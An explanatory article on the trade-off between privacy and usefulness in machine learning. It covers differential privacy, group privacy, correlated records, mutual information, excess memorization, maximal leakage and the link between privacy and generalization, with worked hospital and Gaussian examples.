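# The trade-off between privacy and usefulness in machine learning

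## Why is an algorithm that ignores its data perfectly private and useless?

Machine learning is the practice of building programs that learn from examples. A hospital can use the records of past patients to train a program that predicts a disease in new ones, and a company can use a large body of text to train a language model. Many of these examples describe people. The trade-off between privacy and utility arises because a model is useful for the patterns it learns across the examples, but it can also retain details about particular people, which puts them at risk.

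The traditional way to protect privacy is to strip names, addresses and birth dates from the data before sharing it. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) explains that this fails because the remaining fields are often enough to identify people once an attacker has a second dataset to compare with. Releasing only approximate statistics has limits too. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that an attacker can rebuild almost the entire dataset if the statistics are numerous and accurate enough. Researchers therefore wanted a definition of privacy that holds against any attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, became the central one.

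Rastogi, Suciu and Hong (2007), in *The Boundary Between Privacy and Utility in Data Publishing*, remark that removing every record from a database achieves "perfect privacy, but total uselessness", and they put publishing the data unaltered at the other extreme. The machine learning counterpart of the empty database is an algorithm that ignores its training data. It is a good place to start because the main quantities in the subject all take simple values for such an algorithm.

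### Training error, population risk and the gap

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) sets out the standard framework for learning in full. An algorithm receives a training set S of n instances and returns a model W. For the hospital, an instance is one patient's record. The usual assumption is that the instances are independent draws from a single source, such as all the patients a hospital of this kind might see. The algorithm may be randomised, meaning that it makes random choices as it runs and can return different models from the same training set. A training set therefore determines a probability distribution over models, and differential privacy depends on this.

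A loss function scores a model on one instance. For a diagnosis the simplest choice is 0 if the model is right and 1 if it is wrong. The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh instance from the source. It is what anyone who uses the model cares about, and nobody can compute it without knowing the source. The training error is the average loss over the n training instances, which anyone who holds the data can compute. The generalization gap is the first minus the second, so that

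population risk = training error + generalization gap.

The identity is trivial, but it explains why theorists put so much work into bounding the gap. Training error can be measured, and adding a bound on the gap to it gives a bound on the error on new data. The gap alone doesn't show whether a model is accurate. If the gap is zero, the model has the same error on new data as on its training data, and that error could be 1% or 99%.

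The word "generalizes" can mislead here because it has two meanings. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use it only for an algorithm whose population risk is small. *Upper Bounds on the Generalization Error of Private Algorithms for Discrete Data* (2020) uses it for one that performs similarly on new data and on the training data. Under the second definition, an algorithm can generalize perfectly even if it performs badly on both.

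### The constant algorithm

The simplest private algorithm that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe is A(S) = 0. It returns the model 0 whatever the training set S, where 0 stands for any model fixed beforehand. They call it "maximally private" because the output contains no information about the training set. An algorithm that picks its model at random is equally private, as long as the data don't affect the probabilities.

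An algorithm that always outputs the same model has an expected gap of exactly zero between its training error and its population risk. Let w₀ be the fixed model and R(w₀) its population risk. Because w₀ was fixed before the data arrived, its expected loss on each training instance is the same as on any fresh draw from the source, which is R(w₀). The expected training error is therefore also R(w₀), even if the training set has only one record. The same calculation applies to every model the dice-rolling algorithm might select, so its expected gap is also zero.

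On an actual training set, the training error and population risk of a fixed model will differ slightly. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, limits the probability of a large gap. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a training set of n patients, the probability that the two differ by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% with n = 1,000 gives t = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043. So with 95% confidence, the model's training error on 1,000 patients is within 4.3 percentage points of its population risk.

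This calculation does not apply directly to an algorithm that looks at its data, because the algorithm chooses its model after seeing the patients and may choose one that happens to suit them. The classical solution is to require the bound to hold for every candidate model at once. With 1,000 candidate models, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of about 0.073 instead of 0.043. The constant algorithm keeps the smaller margin because it has only one possible model.

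### A thousand patients and three rules

Suppose a hospital holds the records of 1,000 patients, half of whom have a disease, and that half of the wider population has it too. Each record contains a diagnosis and the levels of two blood markers, recorded to many decimal places. Here is how three possible models would perform.

| Model | Error on the 1,000 patients | Error on new patients | Gap | What the model reveals about a patient in the training set |
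|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rule | 50% | 50% | 0 | Nothing |
| Lookup table | 0% | 50% | 50 points | The whole record |
| Threshold rule | 10% | 11% | 1 point | Usually very little, with no guarantee |

The constant rule outputs "no disease" for everyone. It is wrong for the 500 sick patients in the training set and for about half of all new patients. Someone who obtains the rule learns nothing about any patient, because it would have been the same if the hospital had never collected a record.

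The lookup table stores all 1,000 records. If a patient's markers match an entry exactly, it returns the stored diagnosis, and otherwise it answers "no disease". It makes no mistakes on the training set. New patients' markers almost never match an entry to the last decimal place, so for them the table behaves like the constant rule. Anyone who gets hold of the file can read every record. Even someone who can only query the table can learn that a patient with particular markers was in the training set and was ill, because the answer "disease" can come only from a stored entry.

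Giving up privacy does not always make an algorithm more useful. With the lookup table, the hospital gives up all privacy and gets no improvement on new patients. The trade-off exists only among algorithms that make reasonably good use of the information they take in.

The threshold-rule algorithm tries many cut-offs on one marker, in both directions (high means ill, or low means ill), and keeps the combination with the fewest mistakes. The resulting model consists of a direction and a cut-off. It gets 100 of the training patients wrong and does almost as well on new ones. The direction depends on hundreds of patients, so no single record would change it, but the cut-off is more sensitive to individual records. If the algorithm places the cut-off exactly at some patient's marker value, the model contains that patient's exact measurement. An attacker who already knows 999 of the records could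 also rerun the algorithm with each possible value of the last one and rule out every value that produces a different cut-off. How much this reveals depends on the data and on what the attacker knows, which makes it hard to promise patients privacy.

### Differential privacy

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, proposed in 2006 to compare what an algorithm does on two training sets that are almost the same. Call two training sets neighbours if they differ in one record. In the form now in general use, an algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours s and s′ and every set T of possible models,

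Pr[A(s) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(s′) ∈ T] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the algorithm's own random choices. The definition assumes nothing about where the data came from, and the inequality must hold in both directions for every pair of neighbours, however unlikely. T can be any set of models, such as those with a cut-off above 7.2, or those that would lead a particular insurer to conclude that a particular patient is ill. The guarantee therefore covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

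When δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy. For small ε, the factor e^ε is close to 1 + ε. At ε = 0.1 it is about 1.105, so if the insurer would reach its conclusion with probability 20% on one training set, changing the patient's record could raise that probability to at most 22.1%.

A deterministic algorithm can satisfy the pure definition only if it is constant, as Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) point out in the journal version of *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. Suppose a deterministic algorithm returns different models on two training sets. If one set is turned into the other by changing one record at a time, the output must change at some step. At that step, some model has probability 1 on one neighbour and 0 on the other, which no finite ε permits. The threshold rule, as described, therefore has no pure guarantee, and a private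 version of it must use randomness.

The parameter δ is an additive allowance, and it has to be tiny. The 2006 paper gives the example of an algorithm that picks one of the n records at random and publishes it. Changing one record affects the output only if the algorithm picks that record, which has probability 1/n, so the algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Yet every run publishes someone's entire record. With 1,000 patients, δ = 0.001 already permits this. Dwork and colleagues therefore ask for δ much smaller than 1/n. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues caution that δ is not exactly the probability that the ε guarantee fails, though people often read it that way.

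Vadhan shows that a privacy definition cannot drop ε and rely on δ alone. If δ is at most 1/(2n), the algorithm is useless because at least half the time its output does not depend on the data. If δ is 1/(2n) or more, the definition allows an algorithm that publishes a random patient's record half the time. No value of δ gives both usefulness and protection, so the protection has to come mainly from the multiplicative factor set by ε.

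The meaning of a stated ε depends partly on which datasets count as neighbours. In the 2006 paper, neighbours have the same size n and differ by the replacement of one record. In the journal version, they differ by the addition or removal of one record, which hides whether someone took part at all. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε under the add-or-remove definition becomes at most 2ε under replacement.

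The other detail, which usually matters more, is the unit of privacy, meaning what counts as one record. An ε is hard to interpret without it. If the hospital's table has one row per patient, the guarantee protects each patient, but if it has one row per visit, a patient with five visits gets weaker protection. Dwork and colleagues also consider networks, where the unit may be a single connection or a node with all its connections. For text, the unit could be a short sequence, a document, or everything one person has written.

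### Why ε = 0 means ignoring the data

Perfect privacy in this framework means ε = δ = 0. An algorithm that always gives the same output achieves it. A short proof shows that the only other algorithms that do are those that choose their output at random without using the data.

With both parameters at zero, the inequality becomes Pr[A(s) ∈ T] ≤ Pr[A(s′) ∈ T]. It also holds with s and s′ swapped, so the two probabilities are equal for every T. Neighbouring training sets therefore produce the same distribution over models.

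Replacing one record at a time can turn any training set of size n into any other, however different. For example, the hospital's real records can become a list of 1,000 invented patients. Each replacement produces a neighbour of the previous set, so the distribution over models does not change. After at most n replacements, none of the real data are left. (Under the add-or-remove convention, deleting records one at a time until none are left leads to the same conclusion.) The algorithm therefore draws its model from one fixed distribution whatever the data are.

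"Useless" also has an exact meaning here. Without prior knowledge, an algorithm that ignores its data cannot guarantee an expected error rate below 50%. Suppose a high marker mostly means disease in world A, and world B has the same markers but every diagnosis is reversed. Half the patients are ill in both worlds. The two error rates of any fixed rule add up to 100%, so a rule that errs on 11% of patients in world A errs on 89% in world B. An algorithm with ε = δ = 0 picks its rule from the same distribution in both worlds, so its two expected error rates also add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more. A doctor who already knew which world this was could write down an excellent rule without touching the records. That rule would be perfectly private with respect to the records, but the task is to learn from the data, and the doctor would have learnt nothing from it.

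### Groups of records, and a floor under ε

The same step-by-step replacement works when ε is above zero, but each replacement can now multiply the probability of an output by up to e^ε. If two training sets differ in k records, the probability can therefore change by a factor of at most e^(kε). This property is called group privacy. If a table protects single visits at ε = 0.1, a patient with five visits is protected at ε = 0.5, which allows a factor of up to 1.65. If a dataset protects individuals at ε = 1, the factor for a family of four can be as high as e⁴, or about 55.

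When δ is above zero, the additive terms also accumulate. Vadhan bounds their total for k records by k·e^(kε)·δ, which grows quickly with k. At ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the bound passes 1 at about a dozen records, and beyond that it gives no guarantee.

Group privacy helps protect families, but it also limits learning, because the guarantee for k changed records still holds when k = n. Suppose n = 1,000, δ = 0 and ε = 0.0001. For two training sets with no records in common, the probability of any output can differ by a factor of at most e^(1,000 × 0.0001) = e^0.1, or about 1.105. If the algorithm returns "high means ill" with probability 50% on one hospital's data, it must return it with probability between 45% and 55% on any other training set of that size, even one with every diagnosis reversed. Its output is therefore random and almost independent of the data.

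The two worlds turn this into a bound on error. Every set of models is at least e^(−nε) times as likely in world B as in world A, so the expected error in B is at least e^(−nε) times (1 − the expected error in A). If an algorithm is to keep its error at or below r in both worlds, r must be at least 1/(1 + e^(nε)). For 1,000 patients:

| ε | nε | Lowest error that any algorithm could guarantee in both worlds |
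|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 47.5% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 26.9% |
| 0.01 | 10 | below 0.01% |

These are lower bounds, and a real algorithm may do much worse. It would need an ε of at least 0.0021, about twice 1/n, to match the threshold rule's 11%. That bound is only for telling which of two opposite worlds the hospital is in, and finding a good cut-off is harder than that.

Dwork and colleagues pointed out in the 2006 paper that if ε shrinks faster than 1/n, the outputs on any two databases become nearly indistinguishable, and no statistic of the data survives. They noted that this looks odd from the viewpoint of cryptography, which usually requires leakage to fall faster than any polynomial in the size of the input. That requirement is out of reach here because an output with so little leakage would contain no information about the data. Their simplest private count adds random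 noise of typical size 1/ε to the true number. At ε = 0.0001, the typical error is around 10,000 on a count of patients that cannot exceed 1,000.

So a private learner needs ε well above 1/n. Vadhan gives 0.1 as a typical small constant, which for the 1,000 patients is a hundred times 1/n. The noise on a count then falls to around 10 patients. The group bound for wholly different training sets becomes e^100, which is no restriction in practice, so the algorithm can return one rule in world A and the opposite rule in world B. Changing a single patient's record still cannot raise the probability of any outcome by more than 10.5% of its value.

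## How can a model be informative about the population but not about the individual?

With ε = 0.1, the hospital's algorithm can learn from 1,000 records that a high marker level means disease. An insurer who knows a customer's marker level can use this rule to judge the customer's health. Even if the customer is one of the 1,000 patients, the rule would have been almost the same without their record. Whether the customer has lost privacy depends on which two situations one compares.

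### Dalenius's goal

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010) that no useful release from such a database can meet this standard in general.

They illustrate the problem with a database that gives the average height of women of different nationalities. Suppose that a person's exact height is sensitive, and that an attacker knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This fact alone reveals little, but combined with the published average it reveals her exact height, even if she isn't in the database.

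The proof constructs a remark of this kind for any useful release. "Useful" here means that readers learn the answers to some questions that they could not have guessed. Suppose the hospital reports, for each of 40 towns, whether the disease is more common there than in the country as a whole, and that nobody could have predicted any of the 40 answers. Someone who has the data can then do the following:

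1. Write a secret about one patient as a string of 10 bits.
2. Pick a random recipe that condenses the 40 answers into 10 bits that look random.
3. Combine the secret with those 10 bits, flipping each bit of the secret wherever the other string has a 1, and publish the result along with the recipe.

The published string is now an encrypted secret and the hospital's report is the key, so anyone who has both can recover the secret. For strings of these lengths, Dwork and Naor's bounds imply that the published string alone adds only about three percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. Noise in the report doesn't prevent the attack as long as most of the answers remain correct, because error-correcting codes let the attacker rebuild the same key from a slightly wrong report. The attack also needs little computation.

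Nobody is likely to publish such a hint, and Dwork and Naor concede that their attacker is "arguably contrived". The proof shows that no one can promise to prevent breaches of this kind against every attacker, whatever that attacker already knows, but it doesn't show that such breaches are common.

The result is surprising at first, because cryptographers achieve a very similar standard for encrypted messages. They can do so because only the intended recipient of a message has the key. A statistical release has no such key, since the intended analyst may also be the attacker. The constant algorithm from the previous section easily meets Dalenius's standard, because nobody learns anything from its output.

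### The smoker and the study

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) discusses a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes may then raise his premium. By Dalenius's standard, the study has breached the man's privacy because the insurer now knows more about him. But his premium would have risen even if he had refused to take part, since the finding rests on data from many other people. He may also benefit if the finding leads him to quit smoking.

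Differential privacy therefore compares the world after a study that included the man's record with the world after the same study without it. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, express this in terms of an attacker's beliefs. Unlike a before-and-after comparison, theirs works for any distribution of the data and any outside knowledge. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies the theory to the US census, also rejects the before-and-after comparison because it counts learning general facts, such as the link between smoking and cancer, as a privacy violation.

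Suppose the insurer gives the man a 5% chance of developing cancer, and would raise this to 15% after seeing the output of a study that left him out. If the study includes him and satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1, the insurer's estimate after seeing the same output must be between 12.3% and 18.3%. This range follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the 5% by the probability of the output if he develops cancer, divided by the output's overall probability. His record can change both probabilities of the output by a factor of at most e^0.1 each, so it can change the estimate by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. Differential privacy does not limit the rise from 5% to 15% in this way, because that rise comes from what the insurer learned about smokers in general.

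Researchers argued publicly over this distinction when the US Census Bureau prepared to use differential privacy for the 2020 census. Kenny and colleagues tested the new system by predicting the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and where they lived. The predictions were about as accurate with the differentially private data as with the 2010 data, and they concluded that the system might not protect privacy universally. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), a group of ten that included Dwork and Naor, disagreed in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. They wrote that calling such a prediction a breach would "define science to be a privacy attack", because the prediction depends on a statistical relationship between names, places and ethnicity, and can change if a voter moves across the country.

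They are right about what differential privacy guarantees. Someone who wants to keep their ethnicity private may still object to statistics that make it easy to guess, and differential privacy does not prevent such guesses. Whether to publish those statistics is a separate decision.

### Relatives in the same database

The smoker could not have prevented the finding by staying out of the study. Staying out may also fail to prevent much more specific facts about him from being learned if the data include people close to him. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala based their "no free lunch" objection on this problem. They argued that nobody can guarantee both privacy and utility without assumptions about how the data arose, and that differential privacy protects people less than it seems to when records are correlated.

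Suppose an infection is so contagious that either all ten people in a household have it or none do. A clinic publishes the number of cases at their address with ε = 1, adding noise that exceeds any positive x with probability ½e^(−x). An attacker who guesses "all infected" whenever the published number is above 5 is wrong only about 0.3% of the time. If Bob is one of the ten, the published number can change an attacker's odds that he is infected by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000, because all ten records reflect his infection. If only his own record did, ε = 1 would limit the factor to e, or about 2.7.

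If Bob withdraws his record, the true count is either 0 or 9, and an attacker who guesses that he is infected whenever the released count is above 4.5 is wrong about 0.6% of the time. The release therefore exposes Bob's infection, as the critics say, but the defenders are right that his own record made little difference to that.

Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal report a practical attack of this kind in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*. Using data from Gowalla, a location-sharing social network, they inferred a user's sensitive location from differentially private answers by exploiting the user's social ties. They say that differential privacy implicitly assumes independent records, and propose a stronger definition, dependent differential privacy, that adds more noise when records are correlated. To use it, the owner of the data has to know how strong the correlations are.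 An underestimate could leave people with less protection than the definition is supposed to give.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied in the comments under their post that the definition makes no such assumption. It limits the consequences of contributing one's data, however the records are related. In his terms, it conceals the data that comes *from* each individual, not the data *about* each individual. For example, relatives share much of a person's genome, so they can reveal a good deal about it by contributing their own, and McSherry doubts that anyone has a right to stop them. Mittal answered that correlations are normal in social, communication and genetic data, and that engineers often apply differential privacy to such data without checking whether it protects the secret they care about.

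In another exchange under the post, about what the attack measures, McSherry asked why the leakage should be zero when ε is zero. Liu replied that even then it is above zero for an attacker who knows the correlations. But the output of an algorithm with ε = δ = 0 doesn't depend on its data, so it can't reveal anything about them. Whatever such an attacker knows at ε = 0 must come from the correlations they already knew, not from the release.

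Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, trace the disagreement to the difference between correlation and causation. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. One can ask three questions about Ada:

- If someone changes only her entry in the database, how much can the probability of any result change? Differential privacy limits this to a factor of e^ε, however closely the two are related.
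- If someone could change her actual genes before Byron was born, how much could it change? Byron's genes might then differ too, which would affect both entries, so the factor can be as large as e^(2ε).
- How much does an analyst learn about her from the result? This depends on every correlation in the data, and ε alone doesn't limit it.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's entry in the database can affect the output, and this limit holds however the records are related. Critics who want to limit what an analyst can learn about that person have to add an assumption. According to *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025), the usual assumption is either that the attacker already knows every record except the target's or that the records are independent of one another.

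The clinic can protect Bob's household more simply by making the household the unit of privacy. The clinic then has to hide a change of ten cases instead of one, so it needs ten times as much noise for the same ε. This works when the groups are small and known in advance.

Changing the definition of privacy is harder than it seems. In *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, Desfontaines examines a proposal under which a release is private if someone without the target's record could have produced nearly the same output. When the records are strongly correlated, that person can reconstruct the missing record from the others. For example, if every record has an exact duplicate, publishing the entire database unchanged counts as private.

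The smoker example is an extreme case of correlated records. To someone who doesn't yet know whether smoking causes cancer, the records of all smokers are correlated, because each one is evidence about the same unknown fact. A definition of privacy that prevented all learning from correlations would also prevent medical research. We therefore have to decide which shared facts count as knowledge about the population in order to separate it from information about individuals.

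### Mutual information and excess memorization

Information theory makes this decision explicit. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the source of the data, such as whether high marker levels indicate disease or health. Given θ, the n records in the training set S are independent draws from the source. The algorithm takes S as input and returns the model W.

The mutual information between the model and the training set is

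I(W;S) = the average of ln [ p(W | S) / p(W) ],

where p(W | S) is the probability of the model given the training set, p(W) is its overall probability, and the average runs over both training sets and models. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base 2 it is the bit, so one nat is about 1.44 bits. The value is zero exactly when the model is independent of the data. As Rassouli and Gündüz (2018), in *Optimal Utility-Privacy Trade-off with Total Variation Distance as a Privacy Measure*, explain, mutual information is also the average distance between an attacker's beliefs before and after the release, on a standard scale called Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is therefore an averaged form of Dalenius's comparison, and it has the same weakness: knowledge about smokers in general counts as leakage.

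Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, remove this part. Building on work from 2021 by Brown and colleagues, they define excess memorization as the mutual information between model and training set when θ is already known:

I(W;S | θ) = I(W;S) − I(W;θ).

The identity follows from two ways of counting the information that W carries about S and θ together. Counting the information about S first gives a total of I(W;S), because W depends on θ only through S and so carries no further information about θ once S is known. Counting the information about θ first, then adding what W reveals about S given θ, gives I(W;θ) + I(W;S | θ).

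A reader who already knew everything about the population would know that smoking causes cancer, how often, and in which groups of people. This reader couldn't learn anything more about the population from the model, so anything they did learn from it would be about who happened to be in the training set and what their readings were. Excess memorization measures how much this reader would learn.

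For example, suppose that the two worlds of the previous section, in which the marker has opposite meanings, are equally likely, and that each patient's record contains 40 bits of information beyond what the world determines. One algorithm has a fixed cut-off and uses the 1,000 records only to choose the direction of its rule, which it is practically certain to get right. A second algorithm stores the whole table.

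| Model | I(W;S) | I(W;θ) | Excess memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 1 bit | 1 bit | practically 0 |
| Lookup table | 40,001 bits | 1 bit | 40,000 bits |

Both models contain the full bit of information about the population. A reader who already knows which world this is learns nothing more about any patient from the model that stores only the direction, but learns everything about every patient from the one that stores the table.

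The result of the subtraction depends on what θ includes. A pattern found in a single village counts as excess if θ covers only the relation between marker and disease, but as knowledge about the population if θ also includes facts about each village. For Ada and Byron, one has to decide whether their shared genes belong to θ, since the mathematics doesn't determine this. Even a careful learner can't always avoid excess memorization, because Feldman and colleagues prove that some tasks require it of every accurate algorithm that has few examples.

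The other limitation is that excess memorization is an average, so it does not distinguish a small chance that everyone loses their privacy from the certainty that one person does. Suppose an algorithm publishes the hospital's entire file once in every thousand runs and otherwise publishes nothing. Its excess memorization is 40,000 ÷ 1,000 = 40 bits, the same as if it always published the record of one particular patient.

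### Maximal leakage

Maximal leakage starts from an attacker who wants to guess something about the data. It could be one patient's diagnosis, the whole file, or any other secret that depends on the training set, possibly with some randomness added. The attacker has some chance of guessing correctly before seeing the model, and on average a better chance afterwards. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest ratio between these two chances, over all possible secrets. Rassouli and Gündüz give a formula for it that doesn't require a search through the secrets:

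maximal leakage = log of the sum, over all models w, of the largest value of Pr[W = w | S = s] over the possible training sets s.

For the constant algorithm, the sum is 1, so the leakage is 0. The direction-only rule has two possible models, each of which is practically certain for some training set. The sum is therefore 2 and the leakage is 1 bit, so no secret becomes more than twice as easy to guess. If the algorithm instead reports the true direction 75% of the time and the opposite direction otherwise, the sum falls to 1.5 and the leakage to 0.58 bits. The mutual information falls further, from 1 bit to 0.19.

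The two measures differ much more for the algorithm that publishes the file once in a thousand runs. If all 2^40,000 possible files are equally likely, an attacker's chance of guessing the file is one in 2^40,000 without the algorithm's output and about one in a thousand with it. The ratio is about 2^39,990, so the maximal leakage is about 39,990 bits, compared with 40 bits of mutual information.

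Maximal leakage depends on which training sets are possible but not on how likely each one is, so an analyst can compute it without knowing the source in detail. It counts what the model reveals about the population as leakage, including the link between smoking and cancer.

| Measure | Average or worst case? | Does it depend on the data source? | What a small value means for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
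| Mutual information | Average | Yes | Their beliefs about the training set change little on average |
| Excess memorization | Average | Yes, and on what θ includes | If they already know the population, they learn little more about the training set on average |
| Maximal leakage | Worst case over secrets, average over models | Only on which data are possible | No secret about the data becomes much easier to guess |
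| Differential privacy | Worst case over neighbouring training sets and models | No | One record barely affects what they see |

Differential privacy is the only one of these that sets a separate limit for each record, which leaves room for learning. By the group privacy argument, an algorithm that satisfies pure ε-differential privacy on n records has a maximal leakage of at most nε nats. For the hospital with ε = 0.1, this limit is 100 nats, or about 144 bits, far more than the one bit needed to choose a direction.

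The information measures have an advantage when records are related. Rassouli and Gündüz discuss the linkage inequality, which requires that a release leak no more about a hidden fact than about the data, if the fact affects the release only through the data. Mutual information satisfies this inequality, so a limit on what a model reveals about the whole training set also limits what it reveals about a family's shared gene. Differential privacy doesn't satisfy it in general. In Bob's household, each record has its own limit of ε, but the infection affects ten records, so the release can leak more than ε about the infection.

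### The best utility under a cap

With a measure of leakage, the trade-off becomes an optimisation problem. Choose a cap c, consider every algorithm whose leakage is at most c, and find the one with the highest utility:

U(c) = the maximum of utility(A), over all algorithms A with leakage(A) ≤ c.

Wang, Diaz and colleagues (2018) call this the privacy-utility function in *The Utility Cost of Robust Privacy Guarantees*. The function never falls as the cap rises, because raising the cap adds algorithms to choose from and removes none. For a learning algorithm, utility would usually mean low population risk.

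Whether a model can be useful with almost no leakage depends on how leakage is measured. If it is measured as the mutual information I(W;S) between the model W and its training data S, only algorithms that ignore their data have zero leakage. But the direction-only rule is useful and has practically zero leakage when measured by excess memorization.

An optimal algorithm can also be unacceptable to use on people. Rassouli and Gündüz solve the problem for data consisting of a single yes-or-no value. They measure leakage by the average change in an attacker's probabilities, and utility by mutual information. Suppose the value is a patient's diagnosis, which is equally likely to be positive or negative and is itself the secret. For a leakage cap of 0.05, their formula gives a best utility of 0.1 bits. One way to achieve this is to publish the true diagnosis 10% of the time and nothing the rest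 of the time. This respects the cap on average, but it fully reveals the diagnosis of one patient in ten. The method satisfies differential privacy only with δ of at least 0.1, far above any sensible value.

Wang and colleagues consider a designer who doesn't know the source and has to estimate it from samples. In their example, a person wants to reveal movie ratings to get recommendations while hiding a political preference that is correlated with them. An algorithm that meets the cap for the estimated source may exceed it for the true one. The size of this risk depends on the number of samples, n, and the number of combinations of secret and observed values, M. With very high probability, the difference between the estimated and true distributions, added up over all combinations, is at most √(20M/n). With two political preferences and ten possible ratings, M is 20, so the bound is 0.63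 for 1,000 samples, which is large given that the maximum possible difference is 2, and 0.02 for a million.

Their remedy is to enforce the cap for every source within that distance of the estimate, which lowers the utility the designer can guarantee. Differential privacy avoids the problem because its definition doesn't refer to a source.

### A Gaussian example

Both kinds of information can be calculated exactly when the distributions are normal. A laboratory wants to estimate θ, the typical level of a blood marker in some region. Before any measurements, θ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the n records is θ plus independent normal noise of variance 1, representing differences between patients. The model W is the average of the records plus privacy noise of variance t.

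For a normal signal with independent normal noise, the mutual information is ½ ln(1 + signal variance ÷ noise variance). To find the excess memorization, treat θ as known. The average of the records then varies around θ with variance 1/n, depending on which patients the laboratory happened to test. This variation is what the privacy noise has to hide, so

I(W;S | θ) = ½ ln(1 + 1/(nt)).

To find the information about the population, treat θ as the signal. The differences between patients and the privacy noise now both get in the way, with a total variance of 1/n + t, so

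I(W;θ) = ½ ln(1 + 1/(1/n + t)).

The last column of the table gives the expected squared error of the best estimate of θ from W. Without any data, this error is 1.

| Records n | Noise variance t | Excess memorization (nats) | Information about θ (nats) | Squared error for θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.01 |

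With 100 records, the laboratory must choose between low excess memorization and low error. Raising the noise variance from 0.01 to 1 cuts excess memorization by a factor of about 70 but makes the error about 25 times as large. With 10,000 records, it can have excess memorization that low and a smaller error than at either noise level with 100 records.

To keep excess memorization at or below c, the laboratory must add noise with a variance of at least 1/(n(e^(2c) − 1)). With exactly that much noise, W is as informative about θ as the exact average of n(1 − e^(−2c)) records. A cap of 0.35 nats is therefore equivalent to discarding half of the data, whatever the size of the dataset, and a cap of 0.005 nats is equivalent to discarding 99% of it. The stricter cap leaves a laboratory that has 100 patients with the equivalent of one, but it leaves a laboratory that has 10,000 with the equivalent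 of about 100, which is enough for a good estimate.

Without privacy noise, the excess memorization is infinite, because an attacker who knows the exact average of 100 people's records and 99 of those records can calculate the last one to any number of decimal places. With t = 0.01, that attacker learns only ½ ln(1 + 1/(n²t)), or about 0.005 nats, about the last record.

None of the three cases in the table satisfies differential privacy at any useful level. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so the definition has to cover a patient with a reading of one million. Replacing a reading of zero with one million would move the average of 100 records by 10,000, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 1 can't hide such a change. Such readings practically never occur, so they hardly affect excess memorization. To get a guarantee, the laboratory has to limit the readings first, for example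 by replacing any above 4 with 4 and any below −4 with −4. This changes about one record in 200 on average. Replacing one patient's record can then move the average by at most 8/n, which is 0.08 for 100 patients and 0.0008 for 10,000.

Maximal leakage is also infinite until the laboratory limits the records. It is then ln(1 + 8/√(2πt)), which is about 3.5 nats for t = 0.01 and 1.4 nats for t = 1. Increasing the number of patients from 100 to 10,000 makes each one much harder to detect in the average, but the maximal leakage stays the same because it also includes what the average reveals about the region.

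## Does privacy guarantee generalization, and does generalization guarantee privacy?

Private algorithms provably generalize, meaning that the gap between their training error and population risk is small. A private model depends very little on any single record, so it has little opportunity to fit the quirks of its training set. Generalization doesn't guarantee privacy, because an algorithm can have a tiny gap and still publish people's records.

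### Swapping one patient

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes the basic result as folklore. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) credits the connection to Frank McSherry, who had noticed it by 2008. The proof swaps one training instance for a fresh one.

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private. Let S be the real training set, and let S′ be the same set with one of the hospital's patients, say number 17, replaced by a new patient drawn from the same source.

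1. S and S′ are neighbours. For any level z, the probability that the model's loss on patient 17 exceeds z is therefore at most e^ε times as large under A(S) as under A(S′), plus δ.
2. Averaging over all z from 0 to 1 turns these probabilities into expected losses. The expected loss of A(S) on patient 17 is at most e^ε times that of A(S′), plus δ.
3. Patient 17 is not in S′, so A(S′) treats them like any other new patient. Its expected loss on them is the expected population risk.
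4. The same holds for every patient in the training set, and the average of their losses is the training error.

The expected training error is therefore at most e^ε times the expected population risk, plus δ. Exchanging the roles of S and S′ gives the inequality in the other direction:

expected population risk ≤ e^ε · expected training error + δ.

Since the training error is at most 1, the expected gap is at most e^ε − 1 + δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, this bound is 10.5 percentage points. It holds for any source of data and any number of candidate models, whereas the classical margin in the hospital example grew with the number of candidates.

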